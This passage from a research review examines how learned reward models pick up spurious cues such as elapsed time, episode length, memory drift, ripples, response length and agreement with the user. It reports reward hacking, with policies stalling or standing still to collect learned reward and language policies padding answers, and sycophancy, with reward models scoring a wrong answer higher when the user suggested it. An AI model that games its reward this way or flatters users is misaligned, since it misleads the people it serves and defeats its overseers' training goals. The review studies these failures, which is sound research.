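A learned reward can also wrongly favor shorter games. Brown and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks trained with an older method, T-REX, which fits a reward to short snippets of the demonstrations. In Seaquest, this ensemble gave the idle policy a return of −19,818 relative to the weakest of the four trained policies. It also ranked that weakest policy above the other three, which scored more than twice as many points but played for twice as long. A small penalty per step would produce this pattern. Policies trained on the ensemble's reward scored zero in Seaquest, which would be expected if ending the game quickly earned the most reward, though other faults could have the same result.

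Short snippets are a likely source of the problem. A constant added to every step's reward adds the same amount to two snippets of equal length, so comparing them can't determine the constant. Whatever value it has after training applies to every step of a full episode, which rewards survival if the constant is positive and an early end if it is negative.

Comparing clips of equal length stops a Markovian reward model from learning that longer clips are better, but the policy may still favor longer or shorter episodes, because these comparisons don't determine the constant added to each step's reward. If every episode has the same number of steps, this constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't affect which policy is best. If episodes end when the agent dies, falls over or finishes the task, the constant can change which policy is best. The moment at which an episode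 ends also often reveals whether the agent succeeded.

### What an explicit clock adds

A model that receives the step number $t$ can give different rewards to identical behaviour at different times. In the simplest case, its reward is

$$\hat r(s_t,a_t,t) = f(s_t,a_t) + g(t),$$

where $f$ scores the behaviour and $g$ scores lateness. This changes which comparisons protect against a false cue. A constant cancels whenever two clips have the same number of steps, but $g$ cancels only when they cover the same steps of their episodes.

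Suppose a reward model adds $g(t)=0.001t$ to the reward at each step $t$, and take two clips of 25 steps, one starting at step 0 and the other at step 100. If the behaviour in both is equally good, the later clip's total reward is 2.5 higher, which gives it a 92% predicted chance of being preferred. Training could produce such a $g$, making the step number a spurious cue, if clips from late in an episode tend to show the agent closer to its goal.

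The harm again depends on whether the agent can control the length of the episode. In episodes of fixed length, $g$ adds the same total to every policy's return, so it can't change which policy is best. It can still do indirect harm, because it accounts for part of the preferences that $f$ should have explained and may leave $f$ poorly learned. If the agent can delay the end of the episode, $g$ gives it a stronger incentive to stall than a constant reward per step does. Doubling the episode's length doubles the total from a constant reward, but it roughly quadruples the total from $g(t)=0.001t$.

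A neural network can also combine the step count with other inputs, for instance by rewarding the agent for being near the goal late in an episode but not early. Such terms don't cancel even when two clips cover the same steps, and they can change the best policy in any kind of episode.

A reward model can track elapsed time even when the step number is left out of its inputs. In Breakout, the number of bricks left on the screen shows roughly how long the game has lasted. Brown and colleagues plotted the features that their network, which received no step count, had learned for this game. Many of the features reversed as the game went on, and so acted as a measure of elapsed time. The network's preliminary training included predicting how many steps separate two frames of the same recording, a task that encourages such features.

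### Rewards learned from the order of video frames

Some robotics researchers use time as the label on purpose. In a video of an expert doing a task, later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones, so a program can label pairs of frames without human judgment. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to single frames instead of whole trajectories. A network gives each frame a score, and the gap between two frames' scores predicts which came later in the video. The score then serves as a measure of progress, and a policy gets more reward for reaching frames with a high score. The method relies on the demonstrations moving steadily towards the goal.

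A network can predict these labels from anything that changes steadily during the videos. If a wall clock were visible behind the robot, the network could order every pair of frames by reading the clock, without learning anything about the task. Time at worst correlates with the preferred behaviour in human comparisons, but here it is the label itself, and task progress is only one of the things that correlate with it.

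Yang and colleagues warn that a policy trained on the ranking score alone will exploit it in situations the expert videos don't cover, so they train a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a frame came from the expert rather than the policy. The reward is the ranking score multiplied by $\left(D/(1-D)\right)^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha=1$, a frame equally likely to have come from either ($D=0.5$) keeps its full score, and a frame with $D=0.1$ keeps about a ninth. A robot that just waited for the wall clock to advance would lose most of its reward, because the object has already moved in late expert frames.

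Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames to predict how far apart they are in time. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, the target is

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}.$$

Half of the possible frame pairs are in reverse order and have negative targets. If every pair were in forward order, the network could do fairly well by always predicting a positive gap, regardless of the frames. During policy training, the reward for each step is the predicted gap between the frames before and after it. Standing still should therefore earn about zero, and undoing progress should earn a negative reward.

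This design also deals with the summation problem. If the predictions were perfectly consistent, the gaps along a run would add up to the gap between its first and last frames. A robot that took 1,000 steps to reach some position would earn the same as one that took 100, and going in a loop would earn nothing. Real predictions aren't perfectly consistent, and a small positive error on every idle step would bring back the reward for stalling.

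Even so, the method worked well in simulation. With 100 expert videos per task, policies reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten manipulation tasks and beat Rank2Reward and the other methods tested on nine of the ten. The policies also received a bonus for completing the task, which would have limited the benefit of only appearing to make progress.

### Hiding a frame's position from the model

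*Value order correlation*, a common accuracy measure, takes videos of successful demonstrations and compares a model's predicted progress for each frame with the frame's place in the video. A model that scores a whole video could get a perfect correlation of 1 by ignoring the images and giving each frame a higher score than the last.

Generative Value Learning (GVL) guards against counting by shuffling the frames before a general vision-language model estimates the progress in each one. GVL then puts the estimates back in chronological order. The model has to judge progress from the images, although a clock visible in them could still reveal the order. In tests by Liang and colleagues on robots and scenes outside their training data, GVL's value order correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.94 for their own model, Robometer. They ran GVL with a small commercial model, GPT-5 mini, so a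 stronger one might do better.

Robometer could have a similar weakness because it learns partly from time labels. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. Recordings often continue after the robot has finished because the operator is slow to press stop, and these targets would then reward doing nothing at the end. Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each source, estimated when the task was usually complete, and set the target to 1 from that point on. Where the delay varied too much, they didn't use the recordings for progress labels.

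Robometer also learns to choose the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues reduce both videos to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a proxy for quality. They pick a random start and end point in each recording and take frames at equal intervals between those points, so eight frames may cover a few seconds or a whole attempt. They did not compare this with training on videos of different lengths, so it is unknown how much this helps.

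Two results from tests of other parts of the design bear on time as a cue. Trained on progress labels alone, the model had a value order correlation of 0.93. But the agreement between its final scores and the true ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts was only 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding comparisons between videos raised the agreement to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64, while the value order correlation hardly changed. A model can therefore put the frames of a successful video in almost perfect order and still be poor at telling success from failure.

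For the second result, Liang and colleagues reverse part of a video of a successful demonstration and train the model to give decreasing progress to the reversed frames. They intended this to imitate a robot undoing its own work, but it also means that a later frame no longer guarantees a higher target. Of the three kinds of comparison they tried removing, this one mattered most. Without it, agreement with the true ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the gap between the scores of successful and failed attempts shrank by more than half.

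Reducing every video to eight frames removes its duration, which is a causal feature if the labeler prefers faster robots. A robot that folds a towel in ten seconds and one that takes a minute can produce nearly the same eight frames. Liu and colleagues use a standard that favors speed when they justify their method mathematically, with a true reward of −1 for every step until the robot reaches the goal.

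### When the reward really depends on time

In the Timer task of Early and colleagues, a reward model clearly needs to track the number of elapsed steps. The agent loses a point for each step it spends in the treasure zone up to step 50 and gains a point for each step it spends there afterwards. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so the best plan is to wait outside the zone until step 50 and then stay inside, which scores about 50 points.

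A Markovian model has to give the treasure zone a single value, which depends on when the agents in the training data visited. If their visits were spread evenly over the episode, the losses and gains would cancel out and the zone would appear worthless. If most visits came late, the zone would appear valuable at all times, and a policy trained on that reward would go straight there. By arriving at step 11 and staying to the end, it would lose 40 points and gain 50, for a total of 10 instead of 50.

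Early and colleagues found that their Markovian model, which had no step count, predicted returns very poorly. Their recurrent models were not given a step count either, but could build one in their memory. When plotted, the best model's memory states lay along a curve in order of time and were most spread out around step 50, where the reward changes sign. The model learned this structure from the total return of each trajectory, with no explicit indication that time mattered.

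Policies trained with this model's rewards and memory states did slightly better than policies given the true reward and the true step count. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for the policy to use than the raw count. Policies given the true reward but no information about time performed badly, so the policy needed that information just as the reward model did.

The additive clock $g(t)$ would be useless in this task because it adds the same amount to both runs when they cover the same 100 steps. The model has to learn how time changes the value of being in the treasure zone, and equal lengths and matching start times can't cancel this kind of interaction between time and state. Any model flexible enough to learn the Timer task could also learn a false rule of the same form.

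A robot can need a clock or some other record of what has happened even when the true reward doesn't depend on time. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that reaches towards a drawer, puts an object inside and then pulls its hand back, so that the same image appears twice. The robot is four steps from finishing the first time and one step away the second. A model given single frames has to make the same estimate for both, about 2.5 steps, and so undervalues the second. Liu and colleagues propose giving the model a window of recent frames instead, so that it can tell the two occasions apart.

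## Can earlier events and memory states become spurious cues?

Earlier events and memory states can become spurious cues, but only a few experiments have shown this. In one, a recurrent reward model began to score an agent as if the agent held a key it had never collected. In another, reward models gave higher scores to agents that stood still, because a trace of recent movement had correlated with success. But reward models with access to history have often trained better policies than models without it, and in one task a record of a single event greatly improved a policy that had failed. None of the direct comparisons between the two kinds of model tested for spurious cues.

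### A memory state that drifts

In the Key task of Early and colleagues, the agent earns a point per step in the treasure zone only after it has collected a key from another zone. A reward model must learn from the total returns of runs that collecting the key matters, and then track whether it has happened.

The training data came from an agent that moved at random for 100 steps. Each zone covers only 4% of the square, so few random runs visit both in the right order. Early and colleagues therefore discarded surplus runs of the common kinds until they had 5,000 in fixed proportions:

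- In 1,250 runs, the agent never collected the key.
- In 1,250 runs, it collected the key but did not reach the treasure.
- In 2,500 runs, it collected the key and then reached the treasure.

They compared a model without memory to three recurrent models, each with a memory state of two numbers. The first recurrent model predicts the return of the whole run from its final memory state, and they recover the reward for each step by taking the difference between successive predictions. The second predicts a reward at every step and adds them up. The third does the same but also feeds the current position and action directly to its output, so the memory state can be used to represent the past.

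| Reward model | Squared error, return of a run | Squared error, reward for a step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, whole-run prediction | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, step-by-step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Memory, step-by-step rewards, direct link to current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

Memory cut the error in predicted returns by about 95%. However, the last column matters more for training a policy, because a policy learns from single-step rewards. The whole-run model predicted returns best, but its single-step rewards were nearly as inaccurate as those of the model without memory.

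Early and colleagues then fed hand-written runs to the best of their models with a direct link. In three of the four runs, the memory state correctly tracked whether the agent had the key, including one where the agent crossed the treasure zone first and fetched the key later. In the fourth, the agent walked into the treasure zone without the key and stayed there until the end, for a true reward of zero. The memory state started in its usual region for an agent in the treasure zone without the key, then drifted into the region for an agent with the key. From then on, the model behaved as if the agent had collected the key.

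Early and colleagues call this causal confusion and suspect that their sampling caused it. They set a quota for runs that reached the treasure with the key, but none for runs that reached it without the key. Even if the agent had entered the treasure zone in all 1,250 runs without a key, the 2,500 runs with one would have outnumbered them two to one. The true imbalance was probably much larger, and very few runs without the key can have stayed long in the treasure zone. Time spent there was therefore a good sign that the agent had the key, and a memory state can keep a running total of that time. The researchers suggest that a separate quota for runs that reached the treasure without the key might have helped, but they do not report trying it.

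A correct memory of the key switches from "no key" to "key" in the key zone and changes nowhere else. A learned memory can be slightly wrong at every update without much effect on the training error. Suppose, for illustration, that each step in the treasure zone moves the memory state 2% of the way from "no key" to "key". A visit of five steps moves it only 10% of the way, which may barely affect the predicted return. A visit of 50 steps moves it all the way, and the model then predicts a full point of reward for every further step. Short visits in the training data do little to correct this error, because it becomes large only over long visits. A hand-coded record of the key would not have this problem.

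The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from one hand-written run and one trained model. The run was also so unlike the training data that the memory might have drifted for reasons other than a correlation. Making the agent linger in an empty part of the square would help distinguish these two explanations, since time spent there is not a sign of having the key.

The memory state separated runs with the key from runs without it, but it also separated agents by whether they had started on the left or the right, even though starting position has no bearing on the reward. This did no obvious harm here, but starting position could become a spurious cue if the better training runs mostly began on one side.

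Despite the drift, the recurrent model made a smaller mistake than a Markovian model would have. A Markovian model would have given the waiting agent too much reward from the first step, whereas the recurrent model did so only after its memory had drifted.

The same kind of network did well on Charger, a related task in which the treasure's value rises with the time the agent has spent in a charging zone. The memory should build up gradually in this task, and it tracked the charge even when the agent moved in and out of the zone. The model also learned roughly when further charging stops being worthwhile.

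### Why the agents still fetched the key

In the Key task, agents trained on the best model's rewards performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward with a true record of the key. So the drift did not ruin the policies, even though it let agents earn reward for doing the wrong thing.

This is likely because fetching the key yields reward sooner than waiting for the memory to drift. The key zone and the treasure zone are about four moves apart, so an agent that fetches the key can start collecting reward almost at once, while an agent that waits gets none in the meantime. A policy that maximises the learned reward therefore gains little from the false cue. Waiting could become the better strategy if the key were a long detour away or if the memory drifted faster.

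The type of label may also have limited the damage. The labels were simulated returns, which Early and colleagues describe as highly informative and easy to learn from. If the model gives 10 points to a run without the key, whose true return is zero, the squared error is 100, and training strongly penalizes it. A comparison gives much weaker evidence of the error. If the other run earned 60 points, the model predicts the right preference whether it gives the keyless run zero points or 10. Two runs without the key would both earn zero, so comparing them could expose the error only if the labeler could record a tie and training used it. Preference learning might therefore allow more drift, but nobody has repeated the experiment with comparisons.

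Memory still helped when the return labels were moderately noisy. Early and colleagues swapped labels between runs at various rates. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best recurrent model did as badly as the model without memory did on perfect labels.

### Credit for what happens next

A reward model fitted to whole runs can also credit a step for what usually follows it. This may have been useful in Early and colleagues' modified Lunar Lander task, where a spacecraft has to stay on a landing pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover in a zone above it. The true reward depends on how long the craft has been on the pad, so the model needs memory to track the stage of the task.

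The best model learned this dependence, but its rewards differed from the true ones. The true reward for hovering is the same throughout the zone, but the model gave higher rewards in the upper half. It added small penalties near the sides of the screen, where an episode ends if the craft crosses the edge. It also gave some reward for positions between the pad and the hover zone.

Policies trained on these rewards hovered more than policies trained on the true reward. Early and colleagues think the differences from the true reward helped, because a craft in the upper half of the zone is less likely to sink out of it and the rewards on the way up may guide the craft there. Strictly speaking, height within the zone is a spurious cue, because the true reward ignores it and it probably correlated with longer hovering in the training runs. But the link between height and staying in the zone comes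 from gravity, so it holds for any policy.

How much the departures contributed is uncertain, because the learned memory state may also have been easier for the policy to use than the true count, as in the Timer task. The result came from the best five of ten trained models, because training often got stuck. Policies trained with the other two recurrent designs almost never hovered, so having a memory was not enough to cause hovering.

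The habit of crediting early steps for later success is harmful when the link comes from the choice of runs. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which an agent can act safely, for a reward of zero, or gamble. The gamble leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, so it loses on average. The training data consist of four comparisons:

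- The labeler twice prefers a winning gamble to the safe action.
- The labeler once prefers a winning gamble to a losing one.
- The labeler once prefers the safe action to a losing gamble.

The gamble wins in three of its five appearances, rather than one in ten. A per-step model gives one reward to the act of gambling and another to the state that follows, and each preference for a win raises both. The first two comparisons raise the reward for gambling, and the last lowers it. In the remaining comparison, the agent gambles on both sides, so the reward for gambling cancels out. The net effect is upward, and Gao and colleagues found that a trained model rated gambling above acting safely. A policy then collects that reward every time it gambles, including when it loses.

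The gamble is an earlier event that has become a cue for success. Looking at more of the run can remove this false cue. Gao and colleagues let the reward for an action depend on the steps that follow it, so the model can reward a gamble that won without rewarding gambling in general. Before training the policy, they average these rewards over likely futures, which they estimate from a large set of unlabelled runs. The gamble usually loses in those runs, so its average reward falls. Their method uses future context instead of a memory of the past, but it raises a similar question about how much of a run to give the model when it scores a step.

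### Ripples as a record of movement

A history feature can mislead a reward model that has no memory. In three of the six grid worlds of Chen and colleagues, the agent carries a glass of water whose ripples die down when the agent stops. The ripples show whether the agent has just moved, which its current position does not, so the Markovian reward model still receives some information about the past through its input.

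Because calm water nearly always goes with being at the goal in good runs, the comparisons say more about the sum of the two weights than about how to divide it, as with the red and blue boxes. The division can completely change what the policy does. Suppose a run lasts 30 steps and the goal is 10 steps away. Let the learned reward be $a$ for each step at the goal plus $b$ for each step with calm water. Then:

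$$\text{stop at once: } 30b, \qquad \text{walk to the goal and stop: } 20(a+b).$$

Walking is better only if $a > b/2$. With $a=1.2$ and $b=0.8$, the policy walks to the goal. With $a=0.6$ and $b=1.4$, it stands still from the start, although both reward models give 2 points for each step spent standing at the goal. Calming the water takes no effort, unlike waiting for a memory to drift in the Key task, so the policy has a strong incentive to exploit it.

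This threshold may explain why the results of ordinary preference learning varied so much between random seeds. Chen and colleagues gave it 300 comparisons for the empty grid, moving obstacles, lava and fetching tasks, and 600 for the other two:

| Task | False cue | Mean true return | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | ripples | 12.90 | 8.20 |
| Moving obstacles | ripples | 7.17 | 6.56 |
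| Lava | ripples | 8.70 | 12.83 |
| Lava with a changing goal | usual position of the goal | 3.51 | 1.26 |
| Fetching a key | usual colour of the key | 10.60 | 2.85 |
| Going to a door | usual position of the door | 1.58 | 0.31 |

The three ripple tasks have the largest spreads. Chen and colleagues' own learning method averaged 18.1 in the empty grid and 17.7 in the lava task, with standard deviations of about 2, so good policies could be learned in both.

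In the lava task, an agent loses a point for each step it stands on lava, but a model that rewards calm water gives it no reason to avoid stopping there. The five policies' scores average 8.7 with a standard deviation above 11. Scores between 0 and 20 with that average could not vary so much, so at least one policy probably finished with a negative return.

The researchers designed the data to resemble real settings where failures are expensive and therefore rare. They took runs from an almost random policy, a half-trained one and an expert, but limited runs with a return of 5 or less to 10% of the data. This removed many of the runs that could have shown an agent standing in the wrong place beside calm water. They expected the moving obstacles to provide some of these examples, since an obstacle can stop the agent anywhere. The mean return with obstacles was still only 7.17, although the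 obstacles also make the task harder.

More comparisons eventually helped. In a separate test, ordinary preference learning still failed for some seeds with 900 comparisons. With 1,500, its results were about as consistent as those of Chen and colleagues' method. This fits the idea that the data contained some informative runs, but too few for a small sample of comparisons to include them reliably.

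Another test used 25 seeds and counted a run as a failure if the final policy's average return was 10 or less. Ordinary preference learning failed in six runs. At that rate, an experiment with five seeds would have no failures about a quarter of the time, so a few successful runs are weak evidence that a reward model does not rely on a false cue. Chen and colleagues also compared learning methods rather than inputs, so their scores cannot be used to isolate how much the ripples reduced performance.

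### Raw records and a ready-made event

In the Itch Scratching task of Tien and colleagues, the reward model had the history it needed but failed to use it. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target area, the contact point is more than a set distance from the previous one, and the force stays below a limit. The second condition depends on the past, because holding the tool still against the itch is not scratching.

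The tool's previous position and force made up only four of the 42 numbers that the model received at each step.

The pattern is hard to find because no single input correlates consistently with scratching. When a robot scratches back and forth, the tool moves left about as often as it moves right. The average displacement is therefore near zero, and a sum of the current and previous positions with fixed weights cannot separate a scratch from no movement. The model has to calculate how far the tool moved, regardless of direction, and combine that distance with contact and force. A neural network can represent this rule, but simpler correlations are easier to learn.

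Tien and colleagues suspect that this is what went wrong. They measured how the learned reward responded to small changes in each input and found that the response stayed roughly constant over a run. A correct model would respond to movement mainly when the tool was touching the itch. The learned model instead favoured inputs whose relationship to success changed little over time, such as the actions of two joints.

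A "scratched" flag, which directly indicates a successful scratch, improved performance and kept the policy's behaviour closer to the reward model's training data. The estimated distance between the two was 8.6 with the flag and 15.6 without it.

The flag is also a history feature, because its value depends on where the tool was a step earlier. Unlike the ripples, it made the reward model rely less on false cues, because it recorded an event that the true reward depends on. But it also spared the model most of the difficulty of identifying that event from raw records. Its success is therefore good evidence that a summary of the right event can help, but little evidence about whether longer raw records would.

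The relevant event was easier to learn in the Key task. Entering the key zone depends only on the agent's position, and it changes the value of every later visit to the treasure. The recurrent model learned this from returns alone. The scratching model had to learn to detect a brief event defined by several conditions, using only comparisons of whole runs. The experiments also used different networks and labels, so we cannot tell which difference mattered most.

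### The same preferences with and without history

The most direct way to learn how history affects a reward model is to train models with and without it on the same preferences. Kim and colleagues did this by comparing their Preference Transformer with an ordinary per-step model and a recurrent model based on the design of Early and colleagues, which they adapted to learn from comparisons. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips for each task themselves, then trained policies offline, using only a fixed set of recordings.

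The tasks included steering a four-legged robot through a maze, making simulated robots hop or walk, and moving objects with a robot arm. Policies trained with the transformer did better than those trained with the per-step model in ten of the twelve tasks. Those trained with the recurrent model did better in six and worse in six, once by only a quarter of a point. In one large maze, the recurrent model's policy scored zero, compared with 5.9 for the per-step model's.

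History alone cannot explain the recurrent model's poor results, because the transformer also had access to history and learned from the same comparisons. The recurrent model may have been harder to train, or it may have picked up false cues that the transformer avoided. Kim and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They found clearer evidence that some goals need history when they used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do two backflips in a single jump. The robot learned this with rewards from the transformer but not from a per-step model, which has no record of how many times the robot has already turned.

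The size of the general advantage depends on how well researchers tune the per-step model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reports results for a carefully tuned version on eight of the same tasks, trained on the same human preferences. Its training data also included random shorter sections of the labelled clips. This does not work for models with history, because a section cut from the middle of a clip lacks the steps before it. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The tuned model's scores are averaged from its published results for each task.

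| Reward used to train the policy | Mazes | Hopping and walking | Moving objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step model, Kim and colleagues | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Per-step model, tuned | not tested | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| Recurrent model | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| True reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The tuned per-step model beat the transformer's published score in five of the eight tasks and had a higher average in both groups. Most of the transformer's apparent advantage on these tasks may therefore have come from comparison with a weak baseline. The new comparison is somewhat unfair because only the per-step model received extra tuning, and scores on one of the hopping tasks varied widely between runs. The new test also left out the mazes, where the transformer had its largest lead.

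A newer comparison again favours history. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels crowdsourced from 100 people for most tasks and from 10 for the robot-arm tasks. A transformer with access to history did better than a per-step model in twelve of thirteen tasks. The transformer averaged 77.4 against 60.7 on running, hopping and walking tasks, 48.6 against 25.6 on mazes, and 73.4% success against 62.7% on robot-arm tasks. The per-step model did better only at closing a window, by one percentage point.

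Yuan and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that history removes a false cue. A burst of high joint speed may look good at a single step but come just before a fall, and a model given only that step cannot distinguish it from a burst that is actually good. This explanation is plausible, particularly since joint speed misled the reward model in Reacher. However, they did not check what their per-step model had learned, and they do not describe giving it the extra training examples that *Inverse Preference Learning* used.

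Their other experiments give a reason for caution about models that use history. When they increased the number of people providing labels from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons the same, the labels became less consistent, and the transformer's performance fell more sharply than the per-step model's. They also flipped extra labels at random. The transformer lost about 6.8 points for every additional 10% of labels flipped, while a per-step method that filters out suspicious labels lost about 2.5. With 30% flipped, the filtered method scored 59.8 and the transformer 57.0. The filter probably accounts for much of the difference in the second experiment, but both results would be expected if a model that can combine many steps has more ways to fit inconsistent labels.

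The two transformers also handle the past differently from the recurrent model in the Key task. During policy training, each computes rewards from a fixed window of recent steps and starts afresh when the window moves. An error in a memory state therefore cannot build up over a whole run, as it did in the recurrent model when the agent waited for the treasure. But if the agent picked up the key before the window began, the window no longer contains evidence of this. The reward would then have to depend on whatever in the recent steps tends to accompany having the key, which could again be time spent near the treasure.

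None of these comparisons includes a planted history cue that predicts preferences during training but not afterwards. They measure how well policies perform, and a low score could come from a false cue, poor tuning or too little data. Offline training also makes false cues harder to detect, because it usually keeps a policy close to the recorded behaviour. The policy is then less likely to learn behaviour like the spinning arm in Reacher.

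Experiments that plant false cues have also not compared models given more history with models given less. Hwang and colleagues changed the colours of objects between training and testing, but their models encode each step separately and then combine the results, and the study did not test a version that carries memory forward. Chen and colleagues gave every learning method the same ripples. Tien and colleagues added the "scratched" flag but did not compare models with and without the tool's previous position and force. Researchers have shown that history features can mislead a reward model, but they have not measured whether giving a model more history makes it more or less likely to learn a spurious cue.

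## Do reward models for language use length and earlier turns as spurious cues?

Language reward models use both length and earlier turns as cues, though the effect of length has changed. Reward models from around 2023 strongly favoured long answers, and policies trained on them wrote longer ones. Several of the best models tested in 2026 instead penalise wordy answers, sometimes enough to pick a short wrong answer over a long right one. All five models in the same tests often preferred a wrong answer when the user had suggested it. Policies have also added and removed reasoning steps to raise their scores, but that evidence comes from models that learned from judgments of correctness instead of preferences.

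### What the model reads

A language reward model takes as input the conversation so far, called the prompt, and a candidate response. The layer that outputs the score uses the network's internal representation of both, as Yang and colleagues describe in their CausalRM work. That representation usually comes from the last token (a word or part of a word), where the network can draw on all earlier tokens. The reward model therefore has access to the whole history without a step count or a hand-written record.

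A language reward model gives one score to the whole response. It doesn't add up a score for each step, as reward models for games and robot runs do, so a longer response doesn't automatically gain from its length. If the model favours length, it learned to do so from the data.

It helps to split the score into three parts:

$$\hat r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y).$$

Here $a$ depends only on the prompt $x$, $b$ depends only on the response $y$, and $m$ depends on the interaction between the two. Both responses in a comparison follow the same prompt, so $a(x)$ cancels out. An earlier turn can therefore affect a comparison only through $m$, for example if the model scores a response higher for agreeing with what the user said. A general preference for long responses is part of $b$.

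The prompt-only part is also harmless in training if the policy writes a single response, because the policy can't change the prompt. In a longer conversation, the policy's earlier replies become part of the next prompt, so $a(x)$ could reward it for steering the conversation.

### Length in the early models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets, then trained a policy on each reward model. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, with upvotes standing in for preferences. RLCD contains pairs of replies that a language model wrote, one of them under instructions designed to make it worse, so no human compared them.

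| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations are for sets of eight responses to the same prompt, so they don't arise from some questions needing longer answers than others. To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band. In WebGPT it hardly rose, so nearly all of the policy's higher reward came from writing longer answers. The share of the increase that occurred within bands is larger in Stack, partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length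 and the policy had little room to lengthen them.

The reward models favored longer responses much more strongly than the preference data did. People in WebGPT chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, but length accounts for roughly half of the variation in the model's scores (a correlation of 0.72). To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the model's confidence on each training pair and found that it was low for most of them. The pairs it predicted correctly with high confidence were mostly ones where the longer response was preferred, and its confident mistakes were mostly ones where the shorter response was preferred. This resembles the worked example with a noisy causal reading and a reliable cue, because quality is hard to judge from text and length is easy to measure.

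Label imbalance can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers balanced the RLCD data so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

They also trained policies on a reward based only on length, which was highest at a chosen target and fell as responses got shorter or longer. Language model judges then compared each policy's responses with those of the policy before training. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 59% in Stack and 64% in RLCD. The policies trained on learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%, respectively.

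Singhal and colleagues also tried picking the longest of eight responses from the untrained policy. These were longer than the responses from length-only training, but won only 48% of comparisons in WebGPT and 52% in RLCD. Even if the judges favour long answers, training on length must have changed something else they liked about the responses. The learned reward models still did no better than a formula that doesn't depend on the response's content.

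### When length is a good reason

A longer answer is sometimes better. An explanation of how vaccines work may need 300 words, and a 50-word version may leave out something the reader wanted to know. In that case, the information is the causal feature and the length is a side effect. Length can also be a causal feature itself, as when the user asks for one sentence.

Mathematics makes it easy to vary length alone, because padding a correct solution leaves it correct. A labeler could still reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore require only that wordiness not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, rather than that the model be indifferent to length.

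### Length in newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which ranks reward models by accuracy. For each school mathematics problem, they collected a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one of similar length (171 words), and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased model should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is wordy.

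None of the five did. The oldest, a 2023 model based on the DeBERTa network, was no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths. It usually chose the correct solution when that solution was wordy, but only because it was longer. Several newer models were instead less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected it.

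The link between length and reward is now much weaker in ordinary use. Among 64 responses to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was 0.10 for general requests and 0.08 for mathematics problems. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts, the policies and possibly the type of correlation differ, but the gap is very large.

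Fein and colleagues class Skywork-Llama-8B, a leading 8-billion-parameter model, among the models that penalise wordiness, but its scores still rose with length across RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. The DeBERTa model's correlation was 0.61. A positive correlation on this benchmark doesn't prove a bias, because it mixes many prompts, some of which probably call for longer answers.

A policy trained on a newer reward model may not need a length penalty, and adding one can do harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened responses, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty,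 neither confidence nor accuracy changed.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the length penalty redirected the policy from one spurious cue to another. A second cue was available, since Fein and colleagues had found that all five of their reward models, including this one, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was prefaced with an expression of doubt. But a simpler mechanism may also have contributed. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, so a length penalty discourages them directly, and a shorter response leaves less room for working out the answer.

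### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter a user in ways that make the response less accurate. A reward model can encourage this only by comparing the response with something the user said, so sycophancy is a clear case of the prompt serving as a cue.

Fein and colleagues took questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They added a user's suggested answer to each question and checked whether the model now scored the response that agreed with the suggestion highest.

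| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

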